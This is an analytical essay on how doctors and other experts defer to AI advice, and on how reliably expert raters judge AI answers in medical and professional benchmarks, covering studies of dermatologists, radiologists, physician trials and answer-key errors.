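The mathematicians who refereed those proofs were looking for errors in an argument. A doctor who asks an AI about a patient may instead have to choose between its answer and their own. Suppose a dermatologist thinks a patient's red face is one type of rosacea, and the AI suggests another type, with a textbook passage underneath. Even a dermatologist who is good at finding faults in a text may give up a correct diagnosis here, because the AI gives reasons for its answer and nobody has asked the dermatologist to look for an error.

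Deference means following the AI's answer whether or not it is right. Much of the literature calls it automation bias. A doctor who changes their mind isn't necessarily deferring, since the AI may have given them a good reason. To tell the difference, researchers can record the doctor's own answer first, then show the AI's answer, and then look only at the cases where one of the two was right and the other wrong. That gives two reliance rates:

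$$\text{adoption rate} = \frac{\text{switches to the AI's correct answer}}{\text{cases where the doctor was wrong and the AI right}}$$

$$\text{resistance rate} = \frac{\text{correct answers the doctor kept}}{\text{cases where the doctor was right and the AI wrong}}$$

A doctor who always follows the AI has an adoption rate of 100% and a resistance rate of 0%, and a doctor who never follows it has the reverse. The resistance rate is a kind of hit rate, and 100% minus the adoption rate is a kind of false-alarm rate, but both count only cases where the doctor and the AI disagree.

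### Laypeople judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; final version in Nature Medicine, August 2026) compared laypeople with doctors. In the first of its two experiments, 623 people with no medical background read a short tutorial on recognising melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, by warning signs such as asymmetry and irregular borders. Each person then looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each one showed melanoma or an ordinary mole.

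An image classifier gave a verdict on every photograph. The researchers chose the photographs so that each participant saw ten correct verdicts and two wrong ones. Some participants saw only the verdict and the classifier's confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the verdict, similar photographs, or a short explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that can read images. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

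| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

A classifier made each diagnosis and the researchers told GPT-4V to explain it, so when the classifier was wrong, the explanation supported the mistake. In one case the classifier took a harmless but odd-looking mole for melanoma, and the explanation cited the different shapes of the mole's two halves. A participant who had just learned that asymmetry is a warning sign would probably find this convincing, but a dermatologist knows that some harmless moles are asymmetric too. Xu and colleagues say GPT-4V's explanations rarely described features that weren't there, though they often relied on features that were only partly present or hard to see.

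The bare verdict caused most of the loss. Adding a written explanation made the loss 6.5 points bigger, but after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and other characteristics, that difference could have been chance (p = 0.11). A test that combined the gains and the losses found more deference with written explanations than with the bare verdict (p = 0.035). Fluent text therefore probably makes laypeople more deferential, but this experiment is only modest evidence for it.

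Deferring also helped on average. Because the classifier was right five times out of six, participants' accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the AI's help, and it rose most with written explanations. If the effects in the table stayed the same, a written explanation would help more than a bare verdict whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

### Family doctors who barely moved

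The second experiment tested 153 primary care physicians, generalists with an average of six years of practice. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever kind of explanation they saw, and Xu and colleagues call medical expertise a "cognitive firewall".

That conclusion is much weaker than it looks, because the physicians had very little to lose. Their task was to name the disease in a photograph, with up to three guesses and no list of options. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions, such as the rash of Lyme disease. Without the AI, their first guess was right 11.5% of the time. (The laypeople, with two options, started at about 70%.)

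About half of the physicians, roughly 77 people, gave an unaided answer before they saw the AI's. Each judged two or three misleading photographs, for about 190 decisions in total. At an unaided accuracy of 11.5%, around 22 of those answers would have been correct, and only five or six of those cases would have included a written explanation. Even if the physicians had abandoned every correct answer after seeing the AI's, their accuracy on those photographs would have fallen by only 11.5 points.

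The physicians also passed up a lot of good advice. On the four main conditions, the AI was right 80% of the time, but the physicians' first guesses were right only 33% of the time after they had seen its answer. This implies they put the AI's correct diagnosis first in only about three in ten of the cases where it would have helped. They often seem to have listed it lower, since the share of lists containing the right diagnosis rose from 16.1% to about 60%. Physicians could hedge by listing three diagnoses, since a wrong suggestion in second or third place did no harm to the first guess, whereas the laypeople had to choose between two options.

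In Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article, the study's lead author, Orson Xu, suggests that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI's against it, while a non-expert uses the AI's explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible in general, but on these photographs the physician's own diagnosis was wrong almost nine times out of ten, so it can't have been a good check. General wariness of the AI would produce the same results, since a wary physician turns down wrong and right suggestions alike. In the terms of the first section, that would be a greater readiness to object, not better sensitivity.

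### Medical students, and seeing the AI's answer first

The laypeople and the physicians did different tasks, so Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They called participants "deferential" if they were right only on photographs that the AI also got right. Physicians were 6.7 percentage points less likely than students to be deferential, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 13 points. People who knew more about skin disease were 7.3 points less likely to be deferential than those who knew less.

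This supports the idea that expertise protects, but participants could also be labelled deferential because they didn't know the answers. A physician who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a three in four chance of getting all two or three of the photographs with misleading AI answers wrong, and so of being labelled deferential. The students presumably knew less dermatology, so more of them would get the label for that reason alone. The definition also partly guarantees Xu and colleagues' finding that deferential participants had done worse without the AI.

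Deference fell unevenly with medical experience, although Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a web article from Xu's department, claims that physicians' resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". People with 10 to 20 years of experience were 16 points less likely to be deferential than people with one to three years. The difference was only 4 points for people with 5 to 10 years and 3 points for people with more than 20, and either of those smaller differences could easily be chance.

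Seeing the AI's answer first may also increase deference. Half of the participants saw it before giving their own answer. In that half, the share of people who deferred was about 8 percentage points higher among laypeople and 19 points higher among physicians who got written explanations. Columbia DBMI quotes Xu as saying that explanations shown first produced "particularly strong deference" in physicians. However, after the researchers adjusted for participants' backgrounds, the physicians' difference shrank to 12 points and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.15). The laypeople's difference wasn't significant either. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders. Xu and colleagues call this "clear evidence" that clinicians should commit to a diagnosis first, which seems too strong, although the advice may still be right.

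### Dermatologists and an assistant that cites its sources

Experts who usually know the answer are a better test. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* reports a study of 46 physicians working in dermatology, of whom 43 had finished their specialist training and 20 had practised for at least ten years since. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one alone, they saw the answer of an AI assistant called CORA and the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and then kept or changed their own answer. CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, and took its passages from clinical guidelines and a standard textbook.

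The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with thirty-seven of them improving and only one getting worse. When they disagreed with the AI, they adopted its correct answers 64.3% of the time and resisted its wrong ones 64.6% of the time. If adopting a correct answer counts as a hit and adopting a wrong one as a false alarm, d′ is about 0.7. So the physicians were not much better at telling who was right in their own field than the programmers in the earlier section were at judging assertions.

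The rates looked very different depending on whether the physician thought that a citation supported CORA's answer:

| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted correct advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| All cases | 110 of 171 (64%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |

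The right-hand column contains the most alarming result but the fewest decisions. It rests on only 48, so one physician changing one answer would move either percentage by about four points. The reported 95% confidence interval for the 35% runs from 17% to 53%. The gap between 8 of 23 and 23 of 25 is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its true size could be a good deal smaller.

The cause of the gap is also unclear. CORA always showed citations with its answers, and the researchers didn't vary the quality of those citations. The two rows differ only in what the physicians thought of the citations, and they gave that opinion after seeing CORA's answer. Physicians who were already half convinced by the answer may have read the cited passages more generously, which would explain part of the gap. The researchers acknowledge that the result is observational, and they suggest an experiment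 that would pair right and wrong answers with sources that support them, sources that only share their topic and sources that contradict them.

They also suggest how a passage can appear to support a wrong answer. It may discuss the right disease and the right drug without containing the fact that settles the question. A physician who recognises the topic might take that for proof. (The physicians couldn't see which guideline or textbook a passage came from, and another prompt to the same model had highlighted the sentences relevant to the question.)

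Trusting the citations was reasonable, though. When most of the physicians who rated a question thought at least one passage supported the answer, CORA was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% when they didn't. A passage that seemed to support CORA's answer made physicians more willing to accept it, as both columns of the table show. That helped them in the many cases where the answer was right and hurt them in the few where it was wrong.

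The physicians gave up 17 correct answers because of wrong advice from CORA, but kept 61 wrong answers when CORA had the correct one. The counts imply that CORA alone was right in about 87.5% of the 736 decisions, so a physician who always copied its answer would have scored higher than the average physician who used it as advice.

(The physicians changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones in total, and in six of those cases CORA must have agreed with their original answer. So people sometimes talk themselves out of a correct answer with no persuasion from the AI. The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the improvement may also have come from a second look.)

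### Planted errors in a randomised trial

CORA's errors occurred naturally, and too rarely for firm conclusions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, used deliberate errors instead. Its 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual references. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unchanged, and the other half got recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

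Three physicians who didn't know which group each answer came from graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. The group with unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% on average and the group with planted errors scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The participating physicians' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

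Only half of the cases contained errors, so if the physicians did equally well on the rest, the loss on the cases with errors was probably about twice as large, or around 28 points. The effect on a physician who read a wrong recommendation may have been larger still, since only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

But the comparison group had good advice, not no advice. Part of the difference is therefore help that one group got and the other didn't, and the trial can't provide a resistance rate. It also doesn't show whether the course helped, since every participant had taken it. It does show that 20 hours of training doesn't make physicians immune. (Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, later tested a way to reduce the problem, which belongs with the other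 remedies in a later section.)

A wrong answer can mislead an expert without being eloquent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

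| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This experiment is better evidence on experience than the comparison between physicians and students, because all three groups did the same task and were right about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong. The AI gave only a category on a scale, with no supporting argument. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect in ordinary practice, since the researchers first made the AI look reliable and then made it wrong in nearly a third of cases.

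### Drafts that a doctor only has to approve

Some health systems have a language model draft replies to patients' messages, and a doctor edits and sends the drafts. The doctor is supposed to check the draft, but it also acts as advice, because the doctor usually sees it before composing a reply and so has no answer of their own to compare it with. The physicians in Biro's study worked this way, and they caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

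*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that in real pilots doctors used few of the drafts and nearly always edited the ones they used. An edited draft can still contain an error, because a doctor may fix the tone and miss a wrong dose. The drafts were also generally longer than the replies doctors write themselves, which gives doctors more to check.

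*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes a study by Kaur and colleagues in which health professionals found GPT-3.5's replies easier to read and more empathetic than those of real doctors, but no more accurate. Doctors may check a reply less carefully if they assume it is well considered because it is warm and readable, although this study didn't test that.

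Clinicians seem to detect errors better when they already know what the text should contain. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The reviewers presumably knew what had been said. Speech recognition errors may also be easier to see, since a misheard word often makes a sentence nonsensical, while a language model's error usually reads smoothly.

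### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

An answer's length may persuade people, as citations and explanations can, and it did in the UC Irvine experiments from the first section. Each participant judged a model's answers to 40 questions ranging from high-school to professional level.

Mark Steyvers, who led the work, distinguishes two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between how reliable people think the model is and how reliable it is. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people and the model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A longer explanation widens the calibration gap because it raises people's confidence in right and wrong answers alike.

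In a second experiment, the researchers matched the wording of each answer to the model's internal confidence, so an answer might begin "I am not sure the answer is A" or "I am sure the answer is A". Participants trusted the unsure answers much less, and both gaps narrowed. So people respond sensibly to signs of doubt when those signs are informative, but answer length was not an informative sign.

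Most of the participants would have been laypeople on most of the questions, and the experiments didn't compare them with professionals, so they don't show whether experts also find longer answers more convincing. Xu and colleagues found some evidence that explanations affect physicians' and laypeople's confidence differently. Physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better with written explanations than without AI (a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08). For laypeople, written explanations made the match worse when the AI was wrong. The physicians gave so few correct answers, though, that their correlations are fragile.

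### When expertise protects

In these experiments, expertise protected physicians best when they had their own answer and found nothing in the AI's evidence to support the alternative. Dermatologists in that situation kept 23 of 25 correct answers, but expertise protected them much less when the AI's source looked relevant. Long experience in the exact task also helped, as with the mammograms. General medical training and a course on AI were not enough, at least for the physicians in Pakistan.

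An expert can also avoid wrong advice by ignoring all advice, but then misses the correct advice too. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to a language model and 74% for those with only their usual references. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access to it. Many of the physicians with access evidently didn't use the model's better answers, or didn't ask for them in a useful way. Medical Economics reports that people often override an algorithm even after hearing that it is more accurate than they are, and that this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians.

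As models improve, an expert who refuses to change their answer when a model disagrees is more likely to be wrong. In 219 decisions, CORA and the dermatologist disagreed and one of them was right, and CORA was right in 171 of these. The researchers also tested CORA with GPT-5 in place of Llama 4 Scout, and it answered 93% of a larger set of similar questions correctly. When dermatologists disagree with a model that accurate, they will be right even less often. Their judgement is then useful mainly for picking out the few wrong answers, and a d′ of 0.7 is too low to detect rare errors well.

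All the experiments with experts here come from medicine, two of them on skin disease. Lawyers may well behave similarly when an AI cites a real case on the right topic that doesn't decide the point, since it would look relevant in the same way. A programmer who disagrees with an AI about a bug can often settle it by running the code, and so has less need to trust either their own judgement or the AI's.

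## How far experts agree with each other and with the truth

When researchers can't test an answer directly, for example by running code, they usually ask several experts whether it is correct and accept the majority verdict. This treats agreement as a proxy for the truth, but two experts may also agree because they made the same mistake or because nearly all the answers they rated deserve the same verdict.

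Kappa, which came up with *MedHalu* in the section on medicine, corrects for the second problem by taking out the agreement that chance alone would produce. If two raters call shares q₁ and q₂ of the answers correct, chance agreement is

$$p_e = q_1 q_2 + (1 - q_1)(1 - q_2).$$

That is how often they would agree if they kept those habits but assigned their verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

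*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on 3,800 questions from a set of flashcards that German medical students use to revise for exams. Ten physicians marked the answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise. All ten are authors of the paper, and eight seem to work in neurology departments, so many of the questions were outside their specialty. All ten marked the answers to the same 200 questions, and on average two physicians agreed on 84.1% of these answers (kappa 0.61).

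The physicians agreed on 89.1% of the smallest Gemma model's answers and 82.9% of the larger one's. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was lower for the smallest model (0.62) than for the larger one (0.66). The smallest model was right only about 14% of the time, so two physicians who usually mark its answers "incorrect" will often agree even if they don't read carefully.

### From agreement to accuracy

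Suppose two raters are each right with probability p and their errors are independent. On a yes-or-no question they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$\text{agreement} = p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

If the two verdicts are also equally common, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (2p − 1)². An agreement of 84.1% gives a p of about 0.91, so each German physician would be right about 91% of the time. (Equally common verdicts would also give a kappa of 0.68. The physicians' kappa was lower because most of the models were wrong more often than right.)

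This inference fails when raters share mistakes. The physicians all saw the flashcard's own answer while they marked, so if a flashcard was wrong or out of date, those who trusted it made the same error. Suppose all ten physicians did this on 10% of the answers. They would agree perfectly on those answers, and to reach 84.1% agreement overall they would need to agree on 82.3% of the rest, which takes an accuracy of about 90%. Their accuracy on the whole set would then be about 81%, with the same published agreement.

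Disagreement is much firmer evidence about accuracy than agreement is. When two people disagree on a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Physicians who disagree on 15.9% of answers must therefore be wrong on at least about 8% on average, so their average accuracy can't be above about 92%. The 91% estimate is just under that limit, and any mistakes the physicians share would lower their true accuracy.

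The panel's other results don't fit independent errors either. If each physician were right 91% of the time and erred independently, the majority of the other nine would almost never be wrong, so a single physician would match it about 91% of the time. Philipp and colleagues found 88.3%, probably because disagreements cluster on certain difficult answers, where the panel splits and its majority is less reliable. The agreement figures are also inflated because they leave out abstentions. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest.

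For the 3,600 questions outside the shared set, only two physicians marked each answer at first. They produced no majority on 2,770 of the 18,000 answers. The tenth physician's vote then settled 2,537 of those, so the ground truth for about one answer in seven depends on one doctor's deciding vote.

In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of a health benchmark, two physicians graded 911 items, and the researchers then adjudicated a verdict for each. The physicians' agreement, measured by macro-F1, was 0.756 with each other, and 0.858 and 0.898 with the adjudicated verdicts. Those last two scores fall short of perfect agreement by 0.142 and 0.102, which add up to 0.244, exactly the physicians' disagreement with each other. It looks as though the adjudicated verdict never overruled both physicians at once. If so, any error they shared would have become part of the ground truth.

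Reference answers are sometimes wrong. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) showed six medical experts LLM answers to questions from official Polish exams, alongside the official answers. These experts could discard bad questions, whereas the German physicians could only abstain. The six experts discarded 167 of 1,200 items (14%) as poor or outdated.

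The Polish experts' kappa was 0.92, much higher than the German experts' 0.61 for nearly the same task. But the 0.92 comes from a small set of control items, and Lasik and colleagues calculated it after removing one expert as an outlier. That may be sensible if the expert misunderstood the task, but it also removes the person who disagreed most, so 0.92 is a poor guide to how often medical experts agree.

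### Which questions experts agree on

The same experts can agree closely on one question about an answer and poorly on another. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical professionals check answers from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, some of which drew on retrieved medical texts. Two people judged each item in a subset, and the study measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that also handles missing ratings.

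| Question | Items | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Does this citation refer to this retrieved passage? | 416 | 0.93 |
| Does this passage support this statement? | 1,280 | 0.76 |
| Does the answer contain this required point? | 328 | 0.74 |
| Is this statement true? | 972 | 0.51 |

Raters can judge the first three using only what is on the screen, but for the last they depend on what they already know or look up, which differs between clinicians. But part of the drop may come from how alpha is calculated. If most of the statements were true, chance agreement would be high, and alpha would be lower for equally careful raters.

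Experts agree even less about harm. In Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026), *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, four board-certified physicians in internal and family medicine scored 93 AI-written health summaries from 1 to 5. The reliability of the panel's average score was 0.65 for relevance, 0.42 for harm and −0.09 for whether the summary's claims were justifiable. The average score on that last question therefore did not show which summaries were better justified.

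These figures describe the average of four physicians. The standard conversion to a single rater gives about 0.32 for relevance and 0.15 for harm, so one physician's harm score is a poor predictor of another's. If nearly all the summaries were harmless, small quirks in scoring would outweigh any real differences between them, which would lower the harm figure. Either way, a single physician's harm ratings are weak evidence.

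Experts' judgments of an answer can differ without contradicting each other, because each expert may notice a different error. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), seven annotators with medical degrees or equivalent expertise marked errors in models' accounts of published hospital cases. Their overlap was 0.27 for the type of error and 0.35 for its risk, where 1 is complete overlap. In one case, GPT-4o had put a patient's history in chronological order. One annotator objected that it left out a gastric bypass six years earlier, which was crucial to the diagnosis. Another noticed that it ignored the timing of two visits to the doctor, and a third that it put some findings at the wrong point in the timeline.

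All three could be right, with each missing errors the others found. If the 0.27 index measured only which errors people found, and nobody raised false alarms, each annotator would have caught about 43% of the errors. That figure is only a rough indication because the index also depends on how annotators labelled the errors.

### HealthBench and GDPval

HealthBench, a widely used test from OpenAI, checks whether a chatbot's replies in health conversations meet criteria that physicians wrote. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians who checked the same replies agreed with each other at a macro-F1 of 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme. Coin-tossing would give about 0.5 if the two verdicts (met or not met) were equally common, so agreement on the worst theme was close to chance.

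The same analysis found few causes for the disagreement between physicians, which occurred in about 22.5% of cases. Differences in the design of the criteria explained 3.6 to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, and none of 300 comparisons between specialties was significant. About 82% of the variation was specific to the individual case. Recruiting physicians from a better-matched specialty therefore probably wouldn't reduce disagreement much, at least on this material.

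GPT-4.1, the model that grades HealthBench automatically, scored 0.709 against the physicians. According to the analysis, disagreement among the physicians limits how high any grader could score. This is true, but a model that agrees with doctors about as often as they agree with each other may still make different mistakes. *JHealthBench-L* reports a newer check on 52 cases that overlap with the original HealthBench, in which the automatic graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 and agreement among the physicians was 0.728.

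*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers work products such as slide decks, spreadsheets and legal or financial documents in 44 occupations. Its expert graders needed at least four years' experience in the occupation and had 14 on average. They ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work for the same task, one of them by a human professional. Each comparison took over an hour, yet two graders agreed only 71% of the time.

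If one piece were really better in each pair, and graders made independent errors, 71% would mean that each grader picked the better one about 82% of the time. That is a stretch, since graders could call a tie, and they also weighed structure, style and format, on which there may be no right answer. (The blinding was also leaky, because Grok's work sometimes mentioned Grok by name.)

OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, which Patwardhan and colleagues describe as only 5% below the rate at which experts agreed with each other. The gap is larger than it sounds, because random choices would already agree with the experts about 50% of the time. On the same assumptions, the automated grader would pick the better piece about 75% of the time, compared with 82% for the experts. The researchers still recommend human experts for grading.

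Later versions of GDPval have moved away from expert judges. *WorkFactory* (2026) reports results on GDPval-AA v2.1, in which a language model compares two submissions and the results produce a chess-style rating. One model there scores 1,612, with a 95% interval from 1,594 to 1,631. That narrow interval accounts for the choice of tasks but not for the possibility that an accountant or a lawyer would disagree with the language model's judgments.

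Professionals can agree almost perfectly when the criteria leave no room for judgement. *MKA* (2026) tests AI agents on professional tasks, using criteria such as whether a computed value is within tolerance or a required field is present. Human raters gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time on GDPval's measure, and the automated grader agreed with them 96.2% of the time.

Experts also disagree about what such criteria should include. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts independently wrote marking schemes for the same questions. The schemes averaged 10.7 items, and two schemes for the same question differed by 3.6 items on average. A fixed marking scheme makes graders look more consistent, partly because the agreement figure leaves out disagreement over what the scheme should contain.

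### Near-experts, deep experts and an LLM judge

Most studies have few raters who know the exact topic of an answer. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) tested what deeper expertise changes, using long computer science reports that AI systems had written with citations. The five raters, recruited through the freelancing site Upwork, were four computer scientists and a mathematician. Four had doctorates and one had a master's degree. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the same reports.

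In the first stage, raters got random questions and ranked three reports on each. Two raters gave the same verdict on a pair of reports 55.0% of the time, and raters agreed with the LLM judge 51.6% of the time. Neither figure measures how often anyone was right, because the study has no ground truth. Chance agreement is below 50%, since "tie" was a third possible verdict.

The 55% agreement rate depends heavily on how ties are counted. If one rater called a tie and the other picked a winner, that counted as a disagreement. The paper says that giving half credit for such cases would raise the rate to 82.9%, but half credit for every disagreement would raise it only to 77.5%, so something in that description is wrong. If the 82.9% comes from giving these cases full credit instead, the raters picked opposite winners in about 17% of pairs, which is much less alarming than 55% agreement suggests.

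Agreement also depended on which systems the raters compared. It was 73.1% when they compared a strong system with a weak one and 55.3% when they compared the two best systems. As models improve and become more alike, experts will presumably agree less about which is better, even if their skill stays the same.

In the later stages, the raters first chose questions close to their own expertise (the "near-expert" condition). They then wrote questions on topics they knew very well, often from their own research, and judged the reports on those questions (the "deep-expert" condition). The table shows how often the raters agreed with the LLM judge.

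| What they compared | Near-experts | Deep experts |
|---|---|---|
| Overall ranking | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Average of four separate scores | 66.7% | 58.7% |
| Relevance of the paragraphs | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Coverage of the expected points | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Whether citations support the claims | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Whether claims have full support | 63.3% | 53.3% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that an LLM judge resembles a near-expert more than a deep expert. That is plausible, but the overall gap of about eight points is based on 60 pairs in one condition and 75 in the other, and could easily be due to chance. The two conditions also used different questions, and one of the AI systems changed between them. On relevance, the LLM judge was closer to the deep experts.

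Only one person judged each question in those two conditions, so the results don't show that deep experts agree less with each other. They also don't show who was right when a deep expert and the judge disagreed.

In a follow-up, the researchers went back to 151 disagreements about relevance and showed the raters the model's verdict, with its reasons where it had given any. Near-experts and deep experts kept their own verdict about equally often, only 15 to 17% of the time. Near-experts were more likely to defer to the model, much as the less experienced radiologists were with mammograms, while deep experts were more likely to call the question subjective. Nobody established whether the near-experts were wrong to defer.

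### Answer keys that experts got wrong

A published answer key can be wrong, just as a panel's vote can, because people with limited time write it. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 very difficult questions from specialists in many fields for *Humanity's Last Exam*, keeping only questions that leading models had failed. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, then checked the biology and chemistry questions and found that about 29% of the text-only ones had answers that conflicted directly with peer-reviewed papers. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

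Keeping only questions that models fail increases the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 5% of the submitted questions have a wrong key, and models can answer 70% of the others. The filter removes 70% of the sound questions but almost none of the faulty ones, because a model that gives the true answer to a faulty question is marked wrong. Faulty questions would then make up about 15% of the exam.

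Phan and colleagues later checked a similar set of questions themselves and estimated an error rate of 18%, or 25% with a different way of counting disagreement. The auditors are experts too, and they evidently disagree about what counts as an error. If 18 to 29% of the answer keys are wrong, a model that knew every true answer would score only about 71 to 82% on these questions.

FutureHouse released a smaller, checked set called HLE Bio/Chem Gold. Researchers at Alibaba went further with *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a verified and revised version of the exam. Scores on the original and corrected versions are hard to compare, because a model can gain points just because its correct answers are no longer marked wrong. GPQA probably had less of this problem, because specialists checked its questions in two rounds.

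### When the model knows more than the grader

Suppose a model is right 93% of the time, an expert is right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The model is right and the expert wrong on 0.93 × 0.15, or about 14%, of questions. The expert is right and the model wrong on 0.07 × 0.85, or about 6%. So when exactly one of them is wrong, it is the expert about 70% of the time.

| Model's accuracy | Expert (85% accurate) is the one in error |
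|---|---|
| 75% | 35% |
| 85% | 50% |
| 93% | 70% |
| 98% | 90% |

The GPQA specialists were in this position, and so were the dermatologists who disagreed with their AI assistant.

An expert who grades by comparing the model's answers with their own would therefore underrate a strong model. On yes-or-no questions, this expert would give the model that is right 93% of the time a score of about 80%, and one that is right 88% of the time about 77%. The ranking is still correct, but the gap shrinks from five points to three and a half, so detecting it takes more questions. A benchmark has the same problem if its expert-made answer key contains errors.

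The expert's objections are still worth having. Before the expert looks, the chance that a given answer from the model is wrong is 7%. Once the expert disagrees, it is about 30%. Overruling the model each time would bring the final accuracy down to the expert's own 85%, and ignoring the expert would leave it at 93%. If a reliable source could settle the roughly 20% of questions on which they disagree, only the 1% or so that both got wrong would remain. (Sometimes such a source exists, as with a proof that a computer can check.)

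This depends on the expert and the model making independent mistakes, and they may not if the expert learned from the same textbooks that the model trained on. Errors they share never show up as disagreements. The problem is easier to measure when the grader is also a model. In the German study, five of the models that graded answers had also written some of them. Four of the five marked their own answers more generously than models from other families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. A model that writes a wrong answer will often accept it as correct when grading it.

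## What experts prefer, and what models trained on their preferences learn

*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a clinician who used its voting site to ask two chatbots about a microscope image of brain tissue. One chatbot described signs of a herpes infection that weren't there, and the other mistook the tissue for liver. The clinician recognised the marks of Pick's disease, a rare dementia, and commented that both answers were wrong. The site lets clinicians vote for "neither", but if they had to pick one of the two answers, a wrong answer would have won.

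So a rater who spots every error can still cast votes that contain little information about correctness.

### From votes to a ranking and a reward

Most leaderboards turn votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each chatbot a score s and assumes that the chance of chatbot i beating chatbot j depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

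Two chatbots with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a vote, and a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring one a chance of about 73%. Software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most likely, so it can compare two chatbots that were never matched directly if both were matched against some of the same others. Many sites rescale the scores, as in chess ratings, so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

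Leaderboard scores don't show who voted for what. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example with six chatbots, a to f, in which 60% of voters rank them in alphabetical order and 40% in reverse. Chatbot a beats every rival with 60% of the vote and comes first, although the other 40% rank it last. If that 40% were the experts, their last choice would top the leaderboard. The paper also describes a second set of voters who produce the same head-to-head results, but each voter's favourite is one of the top three. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the head-to-head results, so it gives the chatbots the same scores in both cases.

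Developers use the same formula to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward model, a neural network that scores single answers instead of whole chatbots and tends to give the higher score to the answer people preferred. Then they adjust the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

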